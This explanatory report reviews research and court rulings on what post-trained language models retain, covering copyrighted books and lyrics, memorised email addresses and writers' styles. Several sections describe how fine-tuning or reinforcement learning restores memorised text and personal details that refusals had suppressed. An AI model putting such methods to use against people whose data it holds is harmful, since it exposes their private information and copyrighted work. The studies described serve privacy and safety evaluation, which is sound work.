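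Liu and colleagues quote a May 2025 report in which the US Copyright Office took the view that the third fair use factor may count less against a developer if effective guardrails keep the model from outputting protected material. The Office asked whether the developer has "adopted adequate safeguards to limit the exposure of copyrighted material".

The Office compared this with Google Books, a search service that held full scans of books but showed users only snippets. The court accepted the scans as fair use, partly because it found Google's security impressive. On this reasoning, a developer may keep a complete copy as long as users can't reach it. In the United States, reliable suppression could therefore be enough without erasure.

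Liu and colleagues argue that their results undermine this defence, because fine-tuning removed the protection. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and Gemini through the companies' services, so paying customers could in principle have done the same. A developer could reply that very few users fine-tune a model, and that anyone who does is responsible for the copies the model then produces. The courts in *Bartz* and *Kadrey* did not have to settle that question.

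### When the model itself counts as a copy

In November 2025, England's High Court accepted the developer's position in *Getty Images v. Stability AI*, a case about the image generator Stable Diffusion. It found that the model did not store its training data and so did not infringe copyright in the UK. The finding depends on facts about that model, and Liu and colleagues suggest that evidence of retained copies might have changed the result. Such evidence would also have given a British court a reason to hear a claim about a model trained abroad. Getty took the case to the Court of Appeal in November 2026, according to Pinsent Masons' *Why Getty's appeal won't address all UK AI copyright questions*.

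On 11 November 2025, the Munich Regional Court reached the opposite conclusion about language models, ruling that both the memorisation and the output of song lyrics infringed copyright. GEMA, which collects royalties for composers, lyricists and music publishers, had sued OpenAI over the lyrics. According to the law firm CMS, GEMA claimed that the models had memorised them and output them in response to simple prompts. The court also rejected the defence that German law allows copying for text and data mining, as Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer's *Munich court finds copyright infringement of song lyrics memorised by ChatGPT* explains. The ruling covers only nine lyrics, and the judges considered the law clear enough not to ask the EU's highest court for guidance, according to the European Audiovisual Observatory.

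If memorised text in the weights is already a copy, making the model less likely to recite it doesn't remove the infringement. The retraining experiments are then relevant as proof that a copy exists. GEMA's case was easier to prove because, by its account, simple prompts were enough to produce the lyrics. A claimant would have a harder case if the text appeared only after someone had retrained the model.

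OpenAI appealed in early December 2025, according to the law firm MME (2026). The company's early statements focused on the finding that its models are a copy of their training data, as Preiss and Hersey (2025) report in *OpenAI appeal of German copyright ruling looks to focus on 'memorization'*. In May 2026 the appeal was still pending at the Higher Regional Court in Munich, according to Hogan Lovells' *GEMA v. OpenAI*.

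In July 2026, the Munich Regional Court applied similar reasoning to Suno, a company whose model generates music. The Freelance's *German court finds 'AI' outfit liable for copyright* (2026) reports that the judges treated songs memorised in the model as copies and compared the model to a JPEG or MP3 file, which also stores an inexact version of a work. Rath's *Klage der Gema* (2026) reports that Suno has to pay damages. The comparison works well for songs that users can get back out of the model, but less well for the rest of the training data, because an MP3 file contains a whole recording, while a model may have kept a few lines of a work or none.

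The Court of Justice of the European Union is considering its first case on generative AI, which concerns Google's Gemini and news articles. Advocate General Maciej Szpunar, who advises the court, gave his opinion on 3 November 2026 (McDermott, 2026, *CJEU Advocate General Outlines Copyright Limits for AI News Summaries*). Law360's *AI Developers Get Warning Shot With EU Google Opinion* reports that he suggested Google could be liable for Gemini's answers if they infringe copyright. The opinion does not bind the court, and liability for answers is a separate matter from whether the weights contain a copy.

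The Munich judges recognised that developers can't easily remove training data from a finished model, but still held OpenAI responsible for preventing further infringement. Bird & Bird's *Landmark ruling of the Munich Regional Court (GEMA v OpenAI)* lists possible responses, including output filters, licences and changes to the training of future versions. A filter would block the lyrics in ChatGPT's answers, but it would not remove the copy that the court found in the weights. To address that copy, OpenAI would need permission from the rights holders or a model that no longer contains the lyrics.

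## What happens to memorised personal details?

Post-trained models give out memorised personal details much less often than base models do. But further training can make those details easier to recall again, even when the training data contains nothing personal. In one experiment, training on factual questions more than doubled the number of real email addresses that a large chat model could recall. Post-training also does not consistently protect details that users type into a conversation, and some forms make models more likely to repeat them.

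### Three kinds of disclosure

A chatbot's answer may contain someone's phone number for three different reasons, and studies often report all of them as "privacy leakage".

| What the model discloses | Where it comes from | What would prevent it |
|---|---|---|
| A memorised detail | The weights, because the detail was in the training data | Suppressing or erasing the memory |
| A detail from the conversation | The prompt, or notes and files that the model can read | Judging when sharing is appropriate |
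| An invented detail | A likely pattern, such as a name followed by a common email domain | Admitting that it doesn't know |

Only memorised details can be suppressed or erased. A detail from the conversation is already in the prompt, so the model can copy it without having memorised anything. An invented detail may still be right. If a company builds its addresses from first names and surnames, anyone who knows the pattern can guess an employee's address. Lucky guesses can't explain a copied book passage of several hundred words, but an email address is only a few tokens long. (Working out who wrote an anonymous text is a separate ability, which depends on recognising style.)

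### Memorised addresses in Llama 2

Most tests of memorised personal details use emails from Enron, a US energy company. A federal regulator released the emails during an investigation, and developers have often trained models on them, so researchers can check a model's answers against the originals. In *Decomposed Trust*, Asante, Chowdhury and Li (2025) gave Llama 2 the 50, 100 or 200 tokens that come before an email address and checked whether the model wrote the address next. They tested base and chat models, and versions of both that they had fine-tuned on mathematics or programming.

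The leakage rate is the average of three percentages: how often the model got the whole email address right, the part before the @ sign right, and the domain right. The refusal rate is the share of prompts for which the model declined to give any address. All figures in the table are percentages.

| Model | Leakage, 50 tokens | Leakage, 200 tokens | Whole address, 200 tokens | Refusals, 200 tokens |
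|---|---|---|---|---|
| Base 7B | 1.81 | 2.12 | 0.72 | 0.07 |
| Chat 7B | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 77.11 |
| Base 7B, then mathematics | 1.57 | 1.50 | 0.38 | 0.12 |
| Chat 7B, then mathematics | 0.30 | 0.38 | 0.05 | 33.62 |
| Base 13B | 1.35 | 1.91 | 0.60 | 0.24 |
| Chat 13B | 0.01 | 0.02 | 0.00 | 58.09 |
| Base 13B, then mathematics | 3.45 | 3.99 | 1.49 | 0.12 |
| Chat 13B, then mathematics | 0.47 | 0.71 | 0.30 | 36.04 |

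The chat models recovered no whole addresses at any context length. More context raised leakage in the two original base models but not in the original chat models. Asante and colleagues suggest that base models use a longer context as a stronger cue for recalling memorised text, while alignment training teaches chat models to avoid unsafe disclosures.

Refusals don't fully explain the chat models' low scores. The larger model gave an address for about 42% of the prompts. If those answers had been as accurate as the base model's, it would have got about 0.25% of all addresses right, but it got none. It may have refused mainly the prompts it would have answered correctly. It may also have treated the unfinished email as something to discuss, as chat models do with the opening of a book, and then made up an address.

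Fine-tuning on mathematics brought some of the leakage back. The larger chat model then recovered 0.30% of addresses, half the base model's rate, and its leakage rose with the length of the context, as a base model's does. This looks like suppression, since mathematics problems don't contain Enron addresses. But the same fine-tuning more than doubled whole-address recovery in the larger base model and roughly halved it in the smaller one. In Ma and colleagues' experiment with books, the base model hardly changed, so they could attribute the instruct model's gain to restored access. Here, some of the chat model's gain may come from the fine-tuning itself.

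### Details from the conversation

Li, Krishna and Lakkaraju (2024), in *More RLHF, More Trust?*, found the opposite effect for details in the prompt. They gave four models with 1.4 to 7 billion weights SFT on conversations with an assistant. They then trained each one further, either with DPO or with a reward model and PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. In the privacy test, the prompt listed some people's details, such as phone numbers, with an instruction to keep them private. The user then asked for one of the details. The test had 1,800 prompts covering 18 types of detail.

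Leakage rose by an average of 12% across the models and both methods, mostly in the PPO or DPO stage. Li and colleagues suggest that the preference data made the models more willing to do what the user had just asked, without teaching them why privacy matters. This is compatible with the Llama 2 results, because training that favours helpful replies makes a model less likely to continue an old email and more likely to look something up in the prompt. The models were small and the preference data was general-purpose, so a developer who trains on privacy examples may get a different result.

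Asante and colleagues ran a similar test on Llama 2. The chat models were less likely than the base models to reveal personal details when the prompt included examples of refusals, but more likely to when the researchers designed the prompt to elicit those details. The researchers attribute both results to the chat models' tendency to follow instructions and examples.

An assistant that can read its user's emails or remember earlier conversations has to make harder judgements, because sharing a detail is sometimes right. A doctor's receptionist may need to know about an illness that an employer shouldn't hear about. Goel, Emde and colleagues (2026), in *Privacy Collapse*, tested whether harmless fine-tuning affects this judgement. They wrote 3,000 office requests, each with two equally useful answers. In one, the assistant used whatever files and messages seemed relevant, and in the other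 it first asked the user for permission. They then fine-tuned copies of six models on one set or the other.

The main test had 493 scenarios, none from the training data, in which the model had to decide whether to share something. After training on the answers that used information freely, accuracy fell by an average of 70% relative to the original models, and by up to 98% in GPT-4o mini. After training on the answers that asked permission, it fell by less than 1.5%. The two training sets contained the same requests, so the large drop came from what the answers taught about using information rather than from fine-tuning itself.

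Ordinary datasets had a smaller effect. Training on emotionally supportive conversations lowered accuracy by 20% to 24% in two models, and customer service conversations lowered it by 17% to 19%. Scores on tests of harmful behaviour and general knowledge barely fell, so a developer who ran only those tests would miss the problem.

Training on school mathematics caused almost no loss of judgement in Goel and colleagues' models, whereas mathematics training increased the leakage of memorised addresses in Llama 2 Chat. The two studies used different models, but the contrast suggests that a test of one kind of disclosure can't replace a test of another.

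### Memory or a good guess?

Luo, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, argue that many reported leaks are not memory at all. In their view, the model often completes a pattern that the prompt has already given away. They measure this with an overlap score:

overlap = length of the longest string that occurs in both the detail and the prompt / length of the detail

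Suppose an email signature gives a ten-digit fax number and then a phone number that differs only in the last digit. A model that sees the fax number already has the first nine digits of the phone number in order, so the overlap is 0.9. It could get the phone number right without having seen it before.

Luo and colleagues tested three multilingual models on names, email addresses and phone numbers from the models' training data, in 32 languages. Given the 100 tokens before each detail, the largest model, with 13 billion weights, reproduced 1.08% of email addresses and 0.23% of phone numbers. The average overlap between the prompt and the email address was 0.90 for addresses the model got right and 0.50 for those it got wrong. When the researchers counted only addresses with an overlap below 0.5, the success rate fell almost to zero. The models could also complete details from outside the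 training data when the overlap was high.

The results were similar when the prompt contained only a person's name or other details. About 80% of the email addresses the models got right were at Gmail, and the part before the @ sign was nearly always a version of the name. The models also listed addresses and numbers without being given a name. Some were real, but many were general contact addresses beginning with "info" or "service".

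This objection weakens the Llama 2 comparison. If the base models produced most of their few correct addresses by completing a pattern, the chat models' lower score shows that they complete fewer patterns, not that they withhold more memorised addresses. *DecodingTrust* (2023), the benchmark that the Llama 2 test follows, reduced the problem by excluding Enron's own addresses, which are usually a first name and a surname. A long extract from an email can still contain other clues to an address.

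However, the overlap rule also excludes some details that the model has memorised. If a model has memorised an address that could also be guessed from the person's name, the test would treat it as a guess. Luo and colleagues also tested only pretrained models with at most 13 billion weights. Larger models memorise more, so near-zero recall in these models doesn't show that a model fifty times larger would recall as little. A correct guess may harm the person as much as a memorised detail, so the distinction matters mainly for deciding what the weights contain.

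### Training on facts with no personal data

Researchers already had some evidence that personal details can survive in a model that rarely gives them out. In *The Janus Interface*, Chen, Yan and colleagues (2023) found that fine-tuning on personal data could bring back personal details that GPT-3.5 Turbo and other models seemed to have forgotten. In *Reinforcement Learning on Benign Facts Amplifies Leakage of Memorized Private Data*, Zhang and Mireshghallah (2026) asked whether training without this kind of personal data could have a similar effect.

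Three instruction-tuned models were trained with RLVR on 1,052 short factual questions, many of them about obscure people and things. The correct answers came from Wikipedia, and none of the training data contained an email address. An answer earned a reward of 1 if it included the correct text, 0 if it was empty, and 0.1 otherwise. Training used no KL penalty.

Before and during training, the researchers asked the models for the email addresses of 200 people in the Enron emails. They excluded addresses that matched any of six common patterns, such as first name and surname separated by a dot. They phrased each request in five ways and sampled ten answers to each, so a model had 50 chances to produce each address exactly. In a second test, they asked for a list of Enron addresses without naming anyone.

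| Model | Recalled before training (% of the 200 addresses) | Recalled after (%) | Real addresses listed without a name, before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.5 | 5.0 | 0 | 16 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 5.0 | 13.5 | 5 | 65 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 15.5 | 37.0 | 50 | 83 |

In DeepSeek-V3.1, which has 671 billion weights, the number of recalled addresses rose from 31 to 74 out of 200. The model didn't learn the extra 43 from the new training data, so unless it guessed them, they were already in its weights. The recovery of books by fine-tuning is the same kind of evidence, but here the new data didn't resemble the recovered text.

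Zhang and Mireshghallah conclude that RLVR made stored information easier to reach. The training rewarded the model for retrieving rare facts, and an employee's email address is also a rare fact. The reward may have encouraged guessing as well, because admitting ignorance earned the same 0.1 as a wrong answer. A model could also have earned the full reward by listing several possible answers. If it did the same with addresses, it would have had more than 50 chances to get each one right. The rise in recall would then partly reflect a change in how the model answers, although it would still have to get the right address from somewhere.

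An address counts as recalled in these scores if it appears in at least one of the 50 answers, so a user who asks only once would see it less often.

### What the decoys rule out

The researchers also asked the models for the email addresses of 100 invented people. They had given each of these decoys an Enron address made from a few letters of the name and a two-digit number, and had checked that it did not appear in the emails. The models never produced any of these addresses, before or after training. This shows that the scoring rule isn't so loose that it accepts wrong answers, and that the models don't produce arbitrary addresses by luck.

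The decoys are weaker evidence against educated guesses. To guess a decoy address, a model would need the right two-digit number, even if it had learned how the researchers built the decoys. A real address that passed the filter might be just a nickname and a surname, which is much easier to guess. A model that had only become better at such guesses would score higher on the real people and still score zero on the decoys. A better control would use real addresses with similar formats from a company whose emails were never in the training data.

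In DeepSeek-V3.1's lists, 82.0% of the addresses were real before training and 82.2% were real after. These percentages imply that the model listed about 61 addresses before training, 11 of them false, and about 101 after, 18 of them false. It therefore listed more real and more false addresses after training, without becoming less accurate.

Zhang and Mireshghallah argue that this second test also answers Luo and colleagues' objection, because the prompt names no one and so contains no clue to a particular address. The test answers most of the objection, but the model can still supply a clue itself. If it has memorised from news reports that someone worked at Enron, it can combine that person's name with the company's usual address format. The filter for common formats applied only to the 200 chosen people, so a correct guess of this sort could count as a real address in the lists.

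The size of the effect is also uncertain. The study used one type of detail from one company, and with only 200 people, the result for Qwen3-8B is a rise from one address to ten. The "after" figures come from the checkpoint with the best recall. A full training run would have included about 65 tests, and the highest of that many noisy scores tends to be too high, while the "before" figure isn't inflated in this way. Choosing the best checkpoint is unlikely to explain an increase of 43 addresses in DeepSeek-V3.1, but it could explain part of the increase in the smallest model. The three models also differ in more than size, so the results don't establish that larger models are more affected.

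The instruct models held addresses that they rarely gave out, but the results don't show that instruction tuning had made those addresses harder to reach. The researchers did not test any base models, which might have recalled just as few addresses.

### Refusing and failing to recall

An address can stay private because the model refuses to give it or because the model fails to recall it. The three models differed widely in both respects.

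| Model | Refusals before training (%) | After (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 86.33 | 81.20 |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 12.88 | 7.30 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 | 8.78 | 8.78 |

Qwen3-8B refused 86% of requests. With 50 answers per person, that still left about seven attempts on average, yet the model recalled only one address in 200, so refusal was not the only thing protecting the addresses. DeepSeek-V3.1 almost always tried to answer. The 169 addresses that it did not produce at first were protected mainly because it couldn't recall them within 50 attempts. Training enabled it to recall at least 43 of them within that limit.

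The fall in refusals was too small to explain the rise in recall. In Qwen3.5-397B, the share of requests that the model tried to answer rose only from 87.1% to 92.7%, while the number of addresses it recalled rose from 10 to 27. In DeepSeek-V3.1, the refusal rate did not change. The researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I cannot", so they may have missed other ways of avoiding an answer.

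A safety test that counts refusals will detect training that weakens a model's refusals, but it may miss training that improves the model's recall of personal details. Better recall may even raise the model's score on a general knowledge test. In this study, Qwen3-8B's scores on 60 general knowledge questions stayed in a narrow band. A developer would have to test for personal details directly, before and after each stage of training.

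A model's failure to recall personal details mainly protects people whose details were rare in the training data. Refusals also protect people whose details the model has memorised well, as long as the refusals persist after further training. Well-documented people therefore depend more on refusals, and DeepSeek-V3.1 gave few of them.

### When does a model count as anonymous?

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) covers any information about an identified or identifiable person. If a model's weights contain such information, storing or distributing the model may itself require a legal basis. If the model is anonymous, the GDPR applies only to personal data that goes into or comes out of it.

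In *Opinion 28/2024 on certain data protection aspects* (2024), the European Data Protection Board, which works to keep the application of the GDPR consistent across countries, concluded that models trained on personal data are not always anonymous and that national authorities should decide case by case. A model counts as anonymous only if it is very unlikely that someone could extract personal data from it directly or obtain personal data by asking it questions, intentionally or not. The authorities must consider every means that the developer or anyone else is reasonably likely to use. A model designed to supply personal data from its training, such as one that imitates a particular person's voice, can't be anonymous.

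Both likelihoods have to be "insignificant" for every person in the training data, so a low average is not enough. Llama 2's base models recovered fewer than 1% of addresses, but a model that reliably output one person's address would still not meet the standard.

Suppression helps with only part of this test. The EDPB notes that measures affecting a model's output may make personal data harder to obtain by prompting it, without reducing the risk that someone with direct access will extract the data. Authorities may expect more testing of a public model than of one that only a company's employees can use. The weights of DeepSeek-V3.1 are public, so anyone with enough computing power can train the model further. Zhang and Mireshghallah's results would make it hard to argue that the risk is insignificant for the people whose addresses DeepSeek-V3.1 recalled.

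The Opinion also cautions that a model that resists the best-known extraction methods may not resist others. This matches the technical evidence, since DeepSeek-V3.1 failed to produce 43 addresses in 50 attempts each but produced them after some unrelated training.

Five months earlier, the Hamburg data protection authority's *Large Language Models and Personal Data* (2024) had taken the opposite view, arguing that language models store no personal data. A model splits a name such as "Mia Müller" into fragments and stores only how fragments relate to one another, and the paper argues that these relationships are not information about any particular person. On this view, people can ask a company to correct or delete a chatbot's inputs and outputs, but they have no such rights over the model itself. Unlawful training would also not make it unlawful for another company to use the model.

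The argument from fragments has the same weakness as OpenAI's point that its models consist of numbers, since any file is made of parts that mean nothing on their own. If a model reliably puts the fragments of an unusual address in the right order after the right name, its weights contain that association in some form. PPC Land reports that researchers similarly argued that it doesn't matter how a model encodes the information. The EDPB also accepts that personal data can remain "absorbed" in a model's weights.

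The Hamburg authority has a better argument about effort. EU case law counts information as personal only if someone can identify the person it concerns by lawful means and without disproportionate effort. The authority points out that extraction takes expertise, and that checking the results usually requires the training data, which few outsiders have. It adds that a plausible detail in an answer does not prove that the model memorised it. Luo and colleagues make a similar point.

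Zhang and Mireshghallah could check their results only because the Enron emails are public. Someone without the emails would not know which 18 of the 101 addresses DeepSeek-V3.1 listed were false. But obtaining the list took no special skill, and most of it was correct. The EDPB also counts inaccurate personal data among what people may obtain from a model, so an error rate of 18% would not by itself make the model anonymous.

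Later decisions have not settled the disagreement. Germany's federal data protection authority, the BfDI, took comments until August 2025 on how to handle personal data in AI models. Its *Consultation on the data protection-compliant handling of personal data in AI models* cites the EDPB's Opinion as background. In November 2025, the Munich court held in the GEMA case that a model can contain copies of song lyrics. The law firm Simmons & Simmons points out in *Do LLMs actually store data?* that this view also matters for data protection, for instance when a company builds a service on someone else's model and it is unclear which of them has to comply with the GDPR. But the ruling concerns copyright and doesn't decide when information in a model relates to a person.

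Italy's data protection authority fined OpenAI €15 million in November 2024 for several breaches of the GDPR. The Court of Rome annulled that decision on 18 March 2026, according to the Cross-Border Data Forum's *Generative AI and GDPR Enforcement in Europe*.

Ireland's authority, which had asked the EDPB for the Opinion, supervises many US technology companies because their European headquarters are there. In April 2026, one of its commissioners said that the authority can review whether developers have a valid legal basis for training (Newman, 2026, *AI models must apply 'balancing test' for GDPR reviews on legal basis*). Developers often rely on "legitimate interests", which requires them to weigh their own interests against those of the people in the data. The authority can carry out such a review without deciding what remains in the weights, because the training itself used personal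 data.

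## Can a post-trained model still recognise and imitate a person's voice?

Post-trained models can still recognise some writers from a few hundred words, and they can imitate an author well after further training on that author's books. With only a prompt and a few samples, they tend to write in the Assistant's style instead. Base models stay much closer to human writing when they continue a text. Few studies compare the two kinds of model directly, and those that do mostly measure whether a text looks human, not whether it sounds like a particular writer.

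### Why an assistant has a style of its own

A base model imitates the writer by default, because a continuation that keeps the writer's habits is more probable than one that drops them. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains the model to reply in the style of the example answers, which stays much the same whether the user writes like a lawyer or a teenager.

Training on preferences can strengthen this habit even when a user asks for an imitation. Suppose a base model would continue a blunt, plain diary in the same style with probability 0.9 and in polished prose with probability 0.1. If raters mildly prefer polish, so that the polished version earns 0.3 more reward, the RLHF formula with β = 0.1 multiplies its odds by exp(3), or about 20. Its probability rises from 0.1 to 0.69, so most users would get the wrong voice. Raters who have never read the diarist may not notice the error.

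### The measured difference in style

In *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) took about 12,000 English texts, from podcast transcripts to academic articles, and cut two consecutive pieces of roughly 500 words from each. They gave a model the first piece, asked for 500 more words in the same style, tone and diction, and compared the result with the second. The models were GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, and the base and instruct versions of Llama 3 with 8 and 70 billion weights.

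The researchers counted 66 features from a list that the linguist Douglas Biber compiled to describe how genres differ. The table gives GPT-4o's rates for five of them.

| Feature | Example | GPT-4o's rate relative to human writers |
|---|---|---|
| Present participial clause | "She left, closing the door" | 5.3 times |
| "That" clause as subject | "That he lied was obvious" | 2.6 times |
| Nominalisation (a noun made from a verb or adjective) | "development", "robustness" | 2.1 times |
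| Phrasal coordination | "clear and concise" | 1.9 times |
| Passive without an agent | "The window was broken" | About half |

The instruct versions of Llama 3 also overused the first four features, while the base versions stayed close to the human rates. The 70-billion-parameter models showed much the same patterns as the 8-billion-parameter ones, although they do better on other tests.

Word choice followed the same pattern. GPT-4o used "camaraderie" 162 times as often as the human writers, and "tapestry" appeared in 23% of its texts. The base models did not overuse particular words in this way. The smaller base model used "Deborah" 52 times as often as the human writers, but mainly because it repeated the name 308 times in one text. *Literary Non-Style in LLM-Generated Text* (2026) also finds that language models use a smaller vocabulary than human writers and vary their phrases less.

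Reinhart and colleagues conclude that instruction tuning introduces most of the difference between model and human text. But a simple classifier that adds up the evidence from each feature could still tell a base model's text from a human's about 75% of the time, compared with well over 90% for the post-trained models. A more flexible classifier, which can use combinations of features, did better on the base models too.

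Milička, Marklová and Cvrček (2025), in *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts*, ran a similar test on a collection of contemporary British writing. They placed each text on six dimensions, each of which groups features that tend to occur together. One dimension runs from involved to informational writing, for instance, and another from narrative to non-narrative. A model's shift on dimension d is

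b_d = average of (human continuation − model's continuation) / standard error of (second half − first half of the human text)

The denominator adjusts for the style changes that also occur within a human writer's text. The overall score, where lower is better, is the length of the vector of six shifts. A model with shifts of 3 and 4 on two dimensions and none on the others would score 5.

The base version of Llama 3.1 405B came closest to the human texts, with an average shift about as large as the difference between the two halves of the originals. Davinci-002, an older OpenAI base model, also did well, especially on the dimension that covers situation-dependent references. Human writers often use such references, with words like "here" and "yesterday", but most of the other models replaced them with more explicit ones.

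In one example, a memoir writer reflects on how she used to say "hope so". Llama's base model continued her hesitant reasoning. GPT-4.5 called hope "brave, grounding, life-giving" and introduced a husband named Derek who had caught a virus.

Milička and colleagues compared the chat version of GPT-3.5 Turbo with a version that continues raw text. The chat version changed the style of humour, mystery and romance considerably, but had little effect on journalism and academic writing. The Assistant's style is already informational, so it probably has less to change in those genres.

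The raw-text version of GPT-3.5 had also been through RLHF, so comparing it with the chat version doesn't isolate the effect of post-training. The prompt also changed the chat version's style. With the long system prompt that OpenAI used for ChatGPT, its output resembled that of GPT-4 and GPT-4o more than its own output under a short prompt. Some of the gap between base and post-trained models may therefore come from instructions that describe the model as an assistant.

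Base models also need to know the language well. In Czech, most of them repeated themselves or switched to English. A post-trained model, Claude 3 Opus, scored best, but its score was about as bad as the worst English scores.

Both studies average over thousands of words by many people, which limits what they can show about individual voices. If a model made a chatty writer sound more formal and a formal writer sound more chatty, the errors would cancel out in the average. So a base model could match human writing on average and miss what is distinctive about each author.

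### Different post-training, different habits

Different post-training recipes produce different habits, as we would expect if post-training introduces them. In *The Last Fingerprint*, Freeburg (2026) counted em dashes in essays on everyday topics. GPT-4.1 used 10.6 per 1,000 words, Claude Opus 4.6 used 9.1 and DeepSeek V3 used 7.0, while the instruct versions of Llama used none. Eight essays by human writers averaged 3.2, ranging from 0.3 to 17.1.

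The base version of Llama 3.1 8B used 0.49 dashes per 1,000 words, so Meta's post-training seems to have removed a habit that other companies' training may have amplified. However, Freeburg had only ten samples from the base model, so this rate is based on a handful of dashes. The comparison between companies is better supported, but it can't separate the effects of post-training from those of differences in the pretraining data.

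The Assistant's style also appears when a model is asked to lightly edit someone else's writing. *How LLMs Distort Our Written Language* (2026) reports that essays people wrote with a language model had 50% fewer pronouns, 14% more nouns and 33% more adjectives than essays people wrote themselves. When the researchers asked models for minimal edits to existing essays, the models still cut pronouns by 31% to 56%, whereas human editors typically changed the frequency of any part of speech by less than 5%. Much of what disappeared was first-person writing about the author's own experience.

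### Imitating ordinary writers from five samples

*Catch Me If You Can?* (Wang, Tripto and colleagues, 2025) tested whether post-trained models can imitate people who aren't famous. The test material was news articles, emails, forum posts and blogs by 400 writers. In each test, a model received five texts by one writer and a summary of a sixth, and had to write the sixth in that writer's style. As a baseline, four of the six models also wrote from the summary alone.

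The researchers trained two classifiers on human writing. The attribution classifier predicts who wrote a text, and an imitation succeeds if the right person is among the top five predictions. The verification classifier predicts whether the same person wrote the imitation and the original. The table shows the success rates, in per cent, for Gemini 2.0 Flash, one of the better imitators.

| Genre | Attribution: real texts | Attribution: summary only | Attribution: with five samples | Verification: summary only | Verification: with five samples |
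|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| News articles | 94.9 | 87.7 | 92.2 | 93.9 | 97.4 |
| Emails | 79.8 | 28.9 | 59.6 | 86.0 | 96.4 |
| Forum posts | 89.7 | 19.1 | 35.6 | 53.3 | 65.9 |
| Blogs | 95.5 | 19.6 | 44.3 | 10.4 | 21.3 |

Wang and colleagues conclude that models can partly imitate people in structured genres such as news and email but struggle with blogs and forums. The figures for news are weak evidence of imitation, though. Gemini reached 87.7% without any samples of the journalist's writing, because journalists cover different subjects and the summary reveals the subject. Adding samples raised the figure by less than five percentage points.

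The gain in attribution from the samples is a better measure of imitation. It was about 31 points for emails, 25 for blogs and 16 for forum posts. Even with the samples, the model's blogs were far less recognisable than the real ones. Some of the gain may reflect content rather than style, since five sample emails also reveal names, projects and sign-offs.

Better prompts did little to close the gap. Giving the models ten samples instead of two hardly changed the results. Choosing samples on the same topic as the target made attribution worse, with a fall from 69% to 36% for emails. Wang and colleagues suggest this is because a narrow set of samples shows less of the writer's range.

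The researchers also brought the task closer to what a base model does by adding up to 50 words from the opening of the real text to the prompt and asking the models to continue it. The share of outputs that an AI detector classified as human rose in every genre, and in blogs it went from 9% to 22%. Attribution improved slightly for forum posts and fell in the other three genres. The outputs therefore sounded more human but, outside forum posts, no more like the right person, a difference that the corpus averages don't show.

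When Epoch AI had newer models imitate 99 authors from a few samples each in 2026, the detectors Pangram and GPTZero each still caught about nine in ten imitations. A detector responds to any trace of machine writing, so it would flag even a good imitation that had one telltale habit. *ChatGPT-generated texts show authorship traits that identify them as non-human* (2025) likewise found that prompting only slightly reduces ChatGPT's stylistic differences from human writers.

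### Fine-tuning on an author's books

More training made a much larger difference than better prompts. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (Chakrabarty, Ginsburg and Dhillon, 2025) compared language models with 28 writers, nearly all from leading American creative writing programmes. Both groups wrote passages of up to 450 words in the style of 50 well-known authors, including Han Kang, Salman Rushdie and Margaret Atwood.

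In the first round, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Gemini 1.5 Pro received the same instructions as the human writers, which contained 20 excerpts by the author, a description of the author's style and a detailed account of what should happen in the passage. In the second round, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-4o separately on the complete works of each of 30 living authors, leaving that passage out of the training data.

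Readers then compared a model's passage with a human writer's, without knowing which was which. To judge style, they also saw the author's original. The expert readers were the 28 writers, who never judged their own work, and the general readers were 516 college-educated people. The table shows the approximate share of comparisons in which readers chose the model's passage, converted from the published odds ratios.

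| Question | Readers | Prompted models (%) | Fine-tuned GPT-4o (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which is closer to the author's style? | Experts | 29 | 74 |
| Which is closer to the author's style? | General readers | 51 | 80 |
| Which is better written? | Experts | 27 | 58 |
| Which is better written? | General readers | 57 | 70 |

The odds ratios can make a clear preference look overwhelming. When experts judged style after fine-tuning, the odds ratio was 8.16, but they chose the model about 74% of the time, not eight times out of nine. The ratio is so high because it divides the odds of choosing the model (0.74 to 0.26) by the odds of choosing the human (0.26 to 0.74).

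*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) reports majority votes among three experts per comparison. On style, the experts favoured the human writer in 72.0% of cases when models were prompted, but favoured the model in 81.1% of cases after fine-tuning. The two papers seem to use the same expert judgements, so they count as one experiment.

The experts' verdicts on style deserve more weight than those of the general readers, who barely agreed with one another. But the result is limited because the human competitors were imitators, not the original authors, and because a 450-word passage is weak evidence about a whole novel. The first round also pooled three models, while the second used only GPT-4o.

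Fine-tuning also removed many of the Assistant's habits. The detector Pangram flagged 97% of the prompted passages as machine-written but only 3% of the fine-tuned ones. Features such as the density of clichés explained about 16% of the experts' dislike of flagged text before fine-tuning, and almost none of it afterwards.

### Was the ability lost or only unused?

These results show that post-training doesn't prevent a model from producing an author's voice. They don't show that the model had learned the voice before fine-tuning, because the fine-tuning data contained it. In work on recitation, researchers could fine-tune a model on one set of books and recover sentences from another, which the model could only have learned in earlier training. Here, GPT-4o imitated Rushdie after being fine-tuned on his writing, so it may have learned his style during fine-tuning.

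Two findings suggest that the models already had the ability to imitate an author's voice before fine-tuning. Given the same 20 excerpts, the prompted models wrote worse imitations than human experts, and their errors were often the Assistant's usual ones, such as clichés and ornate phrasing. A model with these tendencies could have learned an author's style and still fail to produce it. The quality of the fine-tuned imitations also had no clear relation to how much the author had written, which would be surprising if the model had to learn each voice from scratch.

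The second finding is weaker than it looks because even the smallest set of books was large. Fine-tuning cost $25 per million tokens, and the total for the cheapest author was $25, including $3 for generating text, so training on that author's books used nearly 0.9 million tokens. On average, fine-tuning used 583 times as many tokens as the prompt did. A few hundred thousand words may be enough to learn a style, and more may add little.

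A better test would use the design of the recitation experiments. Researchers could fine-tune a post-trained model on one group of novelists and ask it to imitate a second group whose books were not in the new data. If experts then preferred its imitations of the second group, the fine-tuning must have made existing knowledge usable or removed the Assistant's habits. Liu and colleagues trained models on Murakami and tested them on other authors, but they measured copying rather than style.

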